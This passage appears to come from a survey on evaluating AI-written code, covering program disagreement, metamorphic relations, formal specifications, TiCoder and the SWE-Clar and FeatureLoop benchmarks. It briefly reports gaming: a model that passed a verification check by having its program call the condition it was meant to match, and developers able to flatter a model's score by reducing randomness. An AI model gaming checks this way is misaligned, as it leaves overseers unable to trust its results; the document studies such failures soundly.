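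The score would barely change even if the model detected the fault and wrote "Monday to Saturday". Suppose each text has ten keywords, and they differ only in "Saturday" replacing "Friday". The texts share 9 of 11 distinct keywords, which gives a completeness of 0.82. With a semantic similarity of 0.95 and a BLEU score of 0.8, the total is 0.91, well above the circle program's score.

The reconstructed text can be more useful than the number. The manager can't read Python, but she would probably notice the word "Saturday" in a short description of her booking page. She would still depend on the model to describe what the code does rather than repeat its comments.

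### Comparing independently generated programs

Agents can easily write a second program to compare with the first. If the two give different outputs for the same input, and that input has only one right answer, at least one of the programs is wrong.

This gives a lower limit on their error rates. Suppose two programs run on 1,000 inputs and differ on 200. Each of those 200 inputs has at least one wrong answer, so the programs have made at least 200 errors between them, or 100 each on average. Their average error rate is therefore at least 10%. In general, if d is the share of inputs on which they differ and e₁ and e₂ are their error rates,

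d ≤ e₁ + e₂, and so (e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ d / 2.

The formula can't be used to tell which program is worse, because either one could have made all 200 errors. It doesn't set an upper limit on errors, since both programs could also be wrong on the other 800 inputs.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove the same inequality for programs drawn at random from one model. A model's incoherence, which they define as the probability that two such programs give different outputs on the same input, is at most twice its error rate. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval and MBPP, then ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task.

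Programs generated for the same task disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where the model had made an error, and on 66% of those in HumanEval. For GPT-4o, comparing two programs per task revealed only 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors, while comparing fifty revealed about 82% but cost roughly five times as much as comparing ten. When no programs disagreed, the average error rate was still 19% for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% for all tasks. Vague task descriptions may account for some of these errors.

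Ranking the 16 models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them with reference solutions, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Valentin and colleagues conclude that incoherence can replace reference solutions for comparing models. That seems reasonable as long as nobody games the measure. When they made GPT-4o's output less random, disagreement revealed 54% of the MBPP tasks with errors, compared with 81% at the most random setting. A developer could therefore make a model look better by making its output less random.

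The inequality also depends on there being one right answer. Two programs written to "remove duplicates" can return different lists that both fit the request, and two booking pages can send differently worded emails that are both right. A disagreement like the one between the lists is still useful, because it reveals an ambiguity that somebody can ask the user about.

### Why agreement proves so little

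Now suppose the user wants every number that appears more than once removed entirely, but all ten programs keep one copy. They agree on every list, so d is 0 and the formula gives only a lower bound of 0 on the error rate. But all ten are wrong on every list that contains a repeat. Adding more programs or inputs won't reveal the error if the programs share the same misreading.

A 1986 experiment with human programmers suggested that shared errors are not rare. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran the versions on a million random inputs and found that different versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

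Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests and ran them on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

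Having three programs vote on each output still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The gain was smaller in Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues' *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers 12 models and 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs' errors were independent. When all the programs came from a single model, the figure was less than 30%. Using different models made more difference than changing the programming language or the instructions, so evaluators who want useful disagreement should use different models.

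Programs can also appear to agree because the tests are too weak to reveal their differences. In *NoTB*, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models from four families write circuit designs for 78 tasks, 70 of which they could evaluate. They first checked for agreement by running the designs on model-written tests. When designs from all four families agreed, they were right 84% of the time with tests by Gemini or GPT, but only 43% with tests by Claude. In one task, Claude's tests could not distinguish four faulty designs from sixteen good ones.

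They then used a formal tool to prove that designs behave identically on every possible sequence of inputs. All four families agreed in this stronger sense on 19 tasks, and their shared design was right on 18 and wrong on one. That is a good result, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. The method gave no answer for the other 51 tasks, or 73%.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) runs several accepted programs on each new test and keeps the test only if all the programs' outputs agree. It describes the result as agreement rather than truth, because accepted programs can share hidden defects.

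Small functions are also much easier to compare than whole applications. Two booking pages may store their data differently and have different buttons, so someone has to decide what to compare before a computer can look for differences. Tambon and Papadakis add that writing many versions of a large program is expensive, so their method uses only one.

### Rules that link several runs

Sometimes a tester doesn't know the right output for any single input but knows how two outputs should be related. Suppose a patient books a slot on the clinic's page and then cancels. (The manager didn't ask for cancellations, but assume the agent added them.) The free slots should then be the same as before, whatever they were:

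```python
before = free_slots(day)
booking = book(day, slot, patient)
cancel(booking)
assert free_slots(day) == before
```

A rule like this is a metamorphic relation. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a chosen way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs are related as the rule requires. Metamorphic testing dates from 1998, and Meta, NASA and Google have used it, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). A computer can check a relation on generated inputs, so the four lines above could test thousands of combinations of days and bookings without anyone working out the expected list for each.

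Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. Its results for a and −a should multiply to 1, because eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1. A tester can check this for a = 0.3 without knowing the value of e⁰·³. The relation needn't involve arithmetic. For example, a search for pages that contain either of two words should return at least as many results as a search for one of them.

However, wrong programs can satisfy these relations. A program that computes 2ˣ by mistake passes the first one for every a, since 2ᵃ × 2⁻ᵃ is also 1. A booking page that never saves anything passes the cancellation test, because its free slots never change. A second relation would catch that page by requiring that a booking remove the chosen slot from the list and leave every other slot in place. The function that offers Saturday appointments could satisfy both, because it treats Saturdays the same way as weekdays.

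The relation can also be wrong. If the clinic doesn't reopen a slot that a patient cancels at the last minute, a correct page will fail the cancellation test. It will also fail if another patient books between the first line and the last. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a violation as a failure that may need further analysis.

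Good relations are hard to find. People usually guess them, extract them from existing data or collect them from a crowd, which leaves their validity uncertain, according to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026). The paper studies programs that look for the best solution under given constraints. These are an exception because mathematics supplies relations that must hold. For example, if a delivery company gets an extra van that it doesn't have to use, the cheapest possible plan can't become more expensive. Mathematics supplies no such relation for a requirement like how a clinic should handle a cancelled appointment.

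### Consistency and intent

All four methods check for contradictions between things that people or models have derived from the request, such as programs, tests and rules. A contradiction is worth investigating because at least one of these, or the request itself, must be wrong or unclear. If there is no contradiction, they are consistent with each other, but they may all omit the same requirement.

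All four methods could miss the clinic's open list of bookings. Tests written from the five requirements wouldn't check who can see the list, and an accurate description of the code would match those requirements. Other programs written from the same request might also leave the list open, and a booking followed by a cancellation would restore the free slots whether or not the list was open. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a systematic review, raises the question of where an oracle gets its authority, and warns that one based only on a model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. The clinic has the authority to decide who may see the bookings, but none of the four methods involves asking the clinic.

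## Can a formal specification or a proof settle the question?

A formal specification states a requirement in a language that a computer can check. A proof can show that a program meets the specification for every possible input, but not that the specification matches what the user meant. Lahiri calls translating an informal request into a formal specification "intent formalization" and argues that AI models should do much of this work. By late 2026, models had become much better at writing proofs than at writing specifications.

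### Four kinds of specification

Lahiri arranges checkable specifications from partial to complete. The clinic's opening hours could take any of the four forms.

| Kind | At the clinic | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Test | On Saturday 12 December 2026, the page offers no slots | The program is right for this one input |
| Run-time contract | Each time the page lists slots, it checks that the day is a weekday and every slot falls within opening hours | The rule has held on every run so far |
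| Logical contract | A proof that the page can never list a slot outside opening hours | The rule holds for every input, under the proof's assumptions |
| Domain-specific language | "Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 17:00, 30 minutes", written in a scheduling language from which a tool generates the code | The code matches the description, if the tool is correct |

Tests and run-time contracts work in ordinary languages such as Python. A run-time contract uses some computing time on every run and detects a fault only when it happens, so a patient who picks a Saturday would see an error message instead of getting a booking the clinic can't honour. A logical contract needs a program verifier, such as the one built into the programming language Dafny. The programmer writes conditions next to the code, and the verifier tries to prove them.

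A domain-specific language covers one narrow subject, so a description written in it can be complete enough to generate the program. In Lahiri's example, 3DGen, AI agents translate the written standards for internet protocols into a language for data formats. A verified tool then turns the result into C or Rust code that reads the data. 3DGen has handled 20 standard formats. For the clinic, somebody would first have to build a language for appointment pages.

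### Testing the specification itself

A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour and complete if it rejects all wrong behaviour. A rule that every slot must start after 9:00 is unsound, because it rejects the valid 9:00 slot. A rule that slots must fall on a weekday is sound but incomplete, because it allows appointments at midnight. A rule that accepts everything is sound, but it is useless because it can't detect any wrong behaviour.

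Nobody can compare a specification directly with the user's intent, so Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, estimates both properties from tests. Each test is a pair (i, o) of an input and its correct output. The specification counts as sound on these tests if it accepts every pair. To estimate completeness, a computer alters each correct output, up to five times in this study, and counts how many altered outputs the specification rejects:

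completeness = rejected altered outputs / all altered outputs.

The method doesn't need a program, so it can check a specification before anyone writes the code.

Lahiri applied it to a Dafny specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the elements two lists share. The researchers who built the dataset had labelled it "strong", their best grade. With simpler names, it reads:

```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in common ==> n in first && n in second
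ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |common| ==> common[i] != common[j]
```

The first line requires every number in the result to be in both input lists. The second forbids repeats. Suppose the inputs are [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], so the correct result is [4,5], and the computer tries five altered results:

| Result | In both lists? | No repeats? | Specification's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4] | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
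| [5] | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| [6] | No | Yes | Rejected |
| [4,5,7] | No | Yes | Rejected |
| [4,5,5] | Yes | No | Rejected |

The specification rejects three of the five, so its completeness is 0.6, the score Lahiri reports. It doesn't require the result to contain all the shared numbers. Even an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no number that could break either rule.

The correction is to replace the one-way implication `==>` ("if") in the first line with the two-way `<==>` ("if and only if"):

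```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in common <==> n in first && n in second
```

A number must now be in the result exactly when it is in both lists, which rules out [4], [5] and the empty list. The line about repeats is still needed because [4,5,5] would otherwise pass. With both lines, all five altered results fail and the score is 1.

The score depends heavily on which alterations are used. If all five had added a wrong number to [4,5], the original specification would also have scored 1. In a later article, Lahiri therefore calls for alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI models make.

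In the 2024 study, Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. Most of those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and the weak ones below it, but at least three "strong" specifications were incomplete. Three others failed the soundness check because of errors in the tests, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

A much larger benchmark had the same problem. For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a formal specification, a Rust solution and a proof. After experts had reviewed the specifications, the team ran the roughly 85% it could convert into programs on wrong outputs and found 60 that were incomplete. In one problem, the task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return -1 for both if the number is absent. Its specification accepted the positions -9 and -8.

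### How well AI models write specifications

Even a partial specification can find faults. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) used models to turn descriptions of functions into postconditions, which are conditions that a function's result must satisfy. When tested on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, the postconditions caught 64 of the bugs, about one in eight. According to Lahiri, these included bugs missed by Daikon, a well-known tool that infers rules only from how a program behaves when it runs. Unlike Daikon, a model can learn from the description what the code should do.

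Seven in eight bugs still went undetected, and developers would also have to deal with wrong postconditions. In the best case, for 75% of the functions, at least one of ten attempts produced a postcondition that agreed with all the tests. When a postcondition is violated, a developer who doesn't yet know about a bug can't immediately tell whether the code or the postcondition is wrong.

Complete specifications are harder for models to write than code. Xie and colleagues gave ten models the VeriContest problems, with one attempt at each task. Working from the plain description, GPT-5.5 did best, writing correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95.4% and a correct specification for 27.2%.

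The notation is part of the difficulty. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) tested six models on Rocq, a language for writing and checking proofs. Only 78% of the specifications from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model, had valid syntax. About 61% passed the first test and 28% passed every test, so using only the first test would have roughly doubled the model's pass rate.

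### From a request to proved code

Models have improved fastest at writing the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% in Lean, a system in which a small program checks every step of a proof. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 proved only 13.8% of the given solutions correct in one attempt. It produced a correct specification, program and proof together for 6.8% of the problems.

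By October 2026, proofs for problems of this kind were cheap. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the specifications and solutions of all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because these agents could submit up to 40 versions of a proof and use Lean's error messages to revise them. The model also matters. Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the benchmark's original Verus rules, except that it had up to ten attempts.

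The agents in that study received specifications that experts had already reviewed. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well the results will carry over to customers' projects, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, studied this problem with real software. They added a formal specification and a proof of a correct fix to each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. AI agents wrote these with access to the original fix and the hidden tests. Each specification had to reject the faulty code from before the fix, and AI auditors tried to find programs that it judged wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

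| What the agent received or had to do | Share of tasks passing the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
| The issue, with instructions to write its own formal specification and prove the code against it | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| The issue and a correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

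The ranges cover three verifiers. A correct specification clearly helped, but the English version helped at least as much on the hidden tests, so most of that gain probably came from the information rather than the formal notation. While building the specifications, the agents checked whether a program could satisfy them and still fail a hidden test, so the specifications probably supply some details that the tests require and the issues omit.

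The formal versions did better than the English one under stricter checks. With the formal versions, the agent succeeded on 93.6% to 95.0% of the tasks when it also had to prove that its code met the specification. With the English specification, only 80.0% of the patches passed the tests without AI auditors finding an input on which they behaved differently from the original fix. The two checks are not equivalent, because a patch can behave differently from the original fix and still meet the specification.

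The same search reduced the success rate without a specification from 85.0% to 58.2%, rejecting nearly a third of the patches that had passed the hidden tests. Some of those patches may be acceptable. When Wang and colleagues inspected patches that behaved differently from the developer's fix, they were certain of an error in fewer than a third.

Writing its own specification did not help the agent. In a separate test, AI auditors approved only 56% of the specifications it wrote, averaged over the three verifiers. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. At the clinic, an agent might specify the free slots correctly but leave out the confirmation email, and still prove that its code meets the specification. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores both how well a specification covers the requirements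 and whether the verifier accepts the code.

### What a proof leaves open

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every case that its assumptions allow. Attempting one would have exposed the clinic's 17:00 slot and the function that offered appointments on Saturdays. Krentsel and colleagues add that the proof system and the program that checks the proof must also be correct. They name seL4, an operating-system kernel, as a real system with such a proof.

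Verification doesn't close the gap between the user's request and the specification, because the verifier receives only the specification. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own system, in which a model writes both the C code and its contract. The proof shows that the code meets the contract, but the contract may not fully express the request.

The environment gap remains because the proof doesn't check its own assumptions. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a proof that a program's data will survive a crash may rely on storage behaviour that the actual device doesn't provide. If the device reports that it has saved the data when it hasn't, a power cut can destroy data that the program was proved to protect.

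Ma and colleagues' proofs also rest on assumptions. They cover a version of the new code written in a language the verifier can handle, while the project runs Python. They also assume certain properties of the existing functions that the new code calls. The team tests these assumptions on many generated inputs and has AI auditors look for counterexamples, but it can't prove they hold, so the proofs still depend partly on testing.

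*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that people approve the specification before the agent starts work, and that evidence from the running software lead to later corrections. But approval helps only if people understand what they are approving.

### Who checks the specification?

The clinic's manager can't read Dafny, but she can read an English account of what a specification guarantees. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to translate a specification into English without giving it the original requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but according to the translation, the result contains "all elements except the last one". The second model detects the error.

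The first model works without the requirement because it might otherwise describe what it expects to find. For instance, a specification that only requires the output to be in increasing order also accepts an empty list, whatever the input. A model that has just read "sort a list" might overlook this.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 362 Dafny specifications of small textbook programs. Of these, 182 did not match their requirement, though the verifier had accepted code for every one. The method scored 93.1% on the main measure, which averages the share of faithful specifications it confirms and the share of faulty ones it disputes. A model that saw the requirement and the specification together scored 84.0%, or 88.9% when it also received a list of common errors and harmless rewordings. In a variant where the second model also saw the formal specification, the advantage almost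 disappeared with the strongest model, so better models may make the separate translation unnecessary.

Another possible check is to formalize the same text twice and compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, did this with the eligibility rules of 96 clinical trials. One model call turned the numerical rules, such as age limits, into a Dafny condition. Another wrote a program from the same text without seeing that condition, and the verifier tried to prove that the two always agree. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the proof succeeded for 59.3% of the usable documents. With a newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, it succeeded for only 34.4%.

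Some of this disagreement comes from the design, because one prompt asked for a literal reading and the other asked the model to infer what the doctors intended. The comparison can still show where a text needs clarification if the two versions are independent. When Maji gave both calls the same list of facts extracted from the text, 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt. In another case, a weaker model passed by writing a program that called the condition it was supposed to match.

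Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, instead write the specification in a formal language close to English and have the user confirm it. Their system, Astrogator, covers Ansible, a language for configuring computers. A request to create a file doesn't specify who should own it or who may read it, and Astrogator is designed to raise such ambiguities with the user. On 21 tasks, its verifier proved 83% of the correct programs correct and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These rates measure the verifier's performance, not how well users can judge the specification.

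### Asking the user to approve tests

Most people find it easier to judge an example than a general rule. TiCoder, a Microsoft Research system, therefore asks the user about individual tests. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for the request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and looks for tests that divide the candidates evenly.
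3. It shows the user the best of these tests and asks whether the test is right.
4. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then asks about another test or shows the remaining programs.

If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

score = min(p, f) / max(p, f).

Suppose ten candidate programs are written to remove duplicates from a list. Seven keep one copy of each number, and three drop every repeated number. A test that expects [1,2,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4] scores 3/7, or about 0.43, because three programs fail and seven pass. A test on [5,6,7] scores 0 because all ten pass. TiCoder would ask the user about the first test, and a "no" would remove the seven programs that keep one copy. If all ten had shared one misreading, the test scores would not have led TiCoder to ask about it.

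A few of these questions can improve results if the user always answers correctly. In a simulation that took the answers from a reference solution, one question raised the share of MBPP problems that GPT-4-32k solved from 67.1% to 81.6%. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, found that such simulated users needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to reach a test they could approve. Fakhoury and colleagues treat their simulated results as an upper limit because real users make mistakes.

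They also studied 15 programmers. Lahiri's later article calls them professional developers, but the original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant, and had to decide which of the suggested programs, if any, was correct. The researchers varied which assistant was used for which task. One assistant showed five programs. The second, TiCoder, first asked participants to approve or reject two tests. The third asked them to type the expected result of each test.

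| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs, no questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45.5 |
| Approve or reject two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28.0 |
| Type the result of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), although with 15 participants it amounts to only six or seven more correct evaluations. The rise to 64% was not significant, and neither were the differences in time. Both versions with questions significantly reduced the reported mental load.

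The conditions favoured TiCoder because the researchers chose the programs and tests in advance so that each test would expose one or two faulty programs. Participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left. Having fewer programs to choose from can't explain the whole improvement, since a random guess would be right 20% of the time with five programs and 33% with three.

The researchers also explained the tasks until the participants understood them, so the study measured whether people can recognise a program that meets a known goal, not whether the questions help them work out what they want. All the participants were programmers and each task was a single function, so the results may not apply to someone like the clinic's manager judging a whole application.

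A user's wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, which can leave the user worse off than with no questions. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant correctly approved the answer 0 when TiCoder showed it with the list [1,2,4,6], but half entered 3 when they had to type the answer themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip tests they are unsure about.

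## How is success measured when the request is incomplete or keeps changing?

TiCoder can ask the user questions, but most evaluations have no user to ask. The agent gets a fixed prompt, writes its code and is graded with fixed tests. Suppose the clinic's manager wants patients to book no more than four weeks ahead but never mentioned it. If the evaluator adds this limit to the prompt, the agent doesn't need to ask about it. If the evaluator leaves it out but tests for it, the agent can only guess, and an agent that would have asked the manager scores no better than one that wouldn't have thought to ask.

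Outside benchmarks, people rarely stop at one prompt. In the sessions recorded in *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back on the agent's output in nearly half of turns. The agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

### Four ways a request can fall short

Each of the four causes of the requirement gap calls for a different response from the agent:

| Problem | At the clinic | What a good agent does |
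|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The manager never says how far ahead patients may book | Asks, or looks for the answer in the clinic's files |
| Ambiguous | "A list of each day's bookings" could mean appointments on that day or bookings made on that day | Asks which she means, ideally with an example of each |
| Conflicting | Every confirmation email must give the reason for the visit, and no email may contain health information | Points out the conflict and asks which rule takes priority |
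| Changed | The clinic starts opening on Saturday mornings | Changes the page without breaking what already works |

An agent can clear up an omission, ambiguity or conflict before it writes any code if it asks and the client knows the answer. But asking at the start can't reveal a decision the client hasn't made yet. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how well an agent finds out what is missing and how well it handles requirements that arrive later. Two benchmarks from October 2026, SWE-Clar and FeatureLoop, each address one of these problems.

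### SWE-Clar: asking before building

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the client's first request and later messages, and two reviewers with industry experience cross-checked the results. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, while a language model given the complete requirements plays the client.

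1. The agent studies the files and asks the client questions. It can ask as many as it likes and decides for itself when to stop.
2. Another model, the supervisor, checks each reply before the agent sees it. It sends back replies that are wrong, incomplete or too generous with information the agent didn't ask for.
3. The evaluator saves the conversation and starts two separate runs from it.
4. In one run, the agent builds the software without further help. The task counts as delivered only if every acceptance test passes.
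5. In the other run, the agent answers about five questions on what the client wants. An AI judge gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong or empty one. There are 512 questions in all.

The two runs have to be separate because a question can reveal a requirement. An agent that reads "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" learns that some don't, and could implement that rule without asking the client about it.

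GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures, delivering 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. It had also helped write the requirements, questions and tests, which may have given it an advantage. GLM-5.3 Flash delivered the fewest tasks, 39%, and scored 73.2% on the questions. The two scores were strongly correlated across the nine models (0.89), but nine is a small sample, and a generally more capable model would probably do better on both even if understanding the client contributed little to the software.

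A more direct test of what asking is worth comes from two models that attempted the same 100 tasks with different information:

| Model | Information | Tasks delivered | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Incomplete request | 6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Incomplete request and client's answers | 49% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Incomplete request | 5% | 35.1% |
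| GLM-5.3 Flash | Incomplete request and client's answers | 39% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 96.2% |

A benchmark with a fixed prompt can only reproduce the incomplete or the complete condition, where the two models score within four points of each other. When the models have to ask for the missing information, Luna leads by ten points, a difference that a fixed prompt would not have revealed. With 100 tasks, that lead could still be due to chance.

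Both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements. In SWE-CoWork, whose assignments are much larger, providing complete requirements didn't increase the number of assignments finished.

The agents could have closed more of the gap, because they stopped asking questions too early. When the conversations ended, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. This is partly because the client's instructions tell it to answer focused questions without volunteering unrelated requirements. If the agent asks for everything at once, the client must ask which part the agent wants to discuss first. The delivery rate therefore depends partly on how forthcoming the evaluator made the client. Many real clients would be more forthcoming, and some less so.

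Li and colleagues also let both models keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Delivery rates fell from 49% to 26% for Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Their question scores also fell, by 13 and 22 points respectively, so the agents understood the requirements less well. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused new answers with their own earlier assumptions. Perhaps the agents also started coding with less information because they knew they could ask later.

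### Right answer, wrong program

One task required a program to report an error if its historical data were malformed, but to return empty results if the data were valid and simply had no entries. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this rule correctly. Its program, however, began by converting whatever it received into a list. An empty dictionary is the wrong kind of data and should have caused an error, but Python turns it into a perfectly valid empty list:

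```python
list({})    # gives []
```

The program then returned empty results and failed the test. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the answer was correct but the program failed the test. In another task, Luna's answer didn't say what a filter should return when nothing matches, but its program handled that case correctly.

Software passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, and for 34% to 68% of those it had got wrong. The agent's answers about the requirements are most useful for finding out why a program failed. If the agent also answered wrongly, it may have needed to ask more questions or read the replies more carefully. If it answered correctly, the fault is probably in the programming. Agents answered 2.8% to 6.4% of the questions wrongly even though the client had fully explained the requirement.

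### FeatureLoop: requirements that arrive in stages

In SWE-Clar the requirements stay the same throughout a task. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark that releases requirements in stages. Its 61 tasks come from 34 existing projects, and each task has two to eight stages. In one task, the agent must first give the drawing program Excalidraw a menu that offers to add shapes to a diagram. The menu must then create a new shape with an arrow connecting it to the old one, and later the arrow must find a new route when the user drags either shape.

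An agent can easily break the menu while working on the arrow, so each stage covers everything that came before. If W is the current state of the project, stage i is complete only if

C_i(W) = b(W) × P_i(W) = 1.

P_i(W) is 1 if the project passes the tests for all requirements introduced up to stage i, and b(W) is 1 if it also passes the tests of its original behaviour. Each is 0 otherwise. At the clinic, an agent that adds working Saturday appointments but lets two patients book the same slot would fail the stage.

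Feng and colleagues tested 12 models with three ways of giving the same requirements. The table also shows the average number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) used per run.

| How the agent receives the requirements | Tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start, in one session | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| In stages | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| In stages, with up to two corrections per stage | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

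This result is compatible with SWE-Clar, where complete requirements gave the best results. Agents in SWE-Clar received some requirements only if they asked, while every agent in FeatureLoop eventually receives them all. The staged agents also had more sessions, and before each new request the evaluator checked the program and asked only for what was still missing. The figures are no reason for clients to hold back what they know. Agents may work better on smaller pieces, or they may just benefit from revisiting the project. Giving agents all the requirements at the start and several sessions to work on them would help separate these explanations.

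A correction describes up to two problems that a user could observe, such as an arrow staying in its old place after a drag. Of the 733 stages that failed at first, only 113 (15.4%) passed within two corrections.

The scoring rule partly explains this. Because every stage includes all earlier requirements, a single fault that the agent never repairs makes every later stage fail. Nine TypeScript tasks, most of them long, produced 354 of the 733 failed stages, and only 14 of those 354 recovered. Among the remaining 379, the recovery rate was 26%, which is still low but better reflects what happens when a user reports a fault in a project that isn't already badly broken.

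The final results also overstate how often a correction saved a task. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without corrections but completed it when they were available. In 57 of these, the successful run never received a correction, so the model did better only because it made another attempt. Chance can also make a model fail with corrections available after succeeding without them, and the average gain of 12.4 points is well outside the margin of error.

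A program can stop meeting requirements it met earlier. Grok 4.6 fixed the first stage of a chat program called NextChat after a correction, then introduced a new error in the second. The error remained through the other four stages while Grok added profiles and colour themes, and at the end the program met one of its six requirements. Across all models, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed and were rechecked at a later stage subsequently failed. In three quarters of the final failures, the agent had not checked what the user would do, or had checked something else, such as an internal function that the running program didn't use.

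*SR-Eval* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, also released requirements in steps. AI agents divided finished programming tasks into two to five steps, each with its own tests. The best of 11 models completed 22.67% of the 314 tasks that involved a single function and 20.00% of the 129 tasks set in larger projects. Those models are now old. A more lasting problem is that the steps are pieces of one finished requirement, ordered to avoid conflicts, so later steps never overturn earlier ones.

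FeatureLoop has the same gap, because it adds requirements without replacing earlier ones. If the manager replaced half-hour appointments with 20-minute ones, the evaluator would have to withdraw the old tests and check that no trace of the old rule remained. According to Feng and colleagues, another benchmark, EvoCode-Bench, does include instructions that conflict with or replace earlier ones.

### Counting the user's effort

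Two agents can deliver the same program after very different amounts of help. FeatureLoop therefore also reports a feedback-discounted score. For a task with K stages it is

score = S × (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K)^(1/K),

where S is 1 if the final program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Each stage gets a weight q:

- 1 if the first stage passes after the agent's first response, or a later stage passes before the user has even asked for it;
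- 0.5 if a later stage passes straight after the request;
- 0.2 if the stage needs one correction, and 0.08 if it needs two;
- 0 if it still fails after that.

An agent that completes three stages without any corrections scores (1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 0.63. With one correction at the second stage, it scores 0.46. If the second stage is still failing after two corrections, the score is 0, even if the agent later repairs the fault and the final program is perfect.

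Four models each completed 43 of the 61 tasks, but their discounted scores range from 40.8% to 45.4%, so the score reveals small differences that the completion rate doesn't. GPT-6 Astra's leading score of 46.5% is better than it sounds, because an agent that fulfilled every request at the first attempt but anticipated none would score only about 65% on these tasks.

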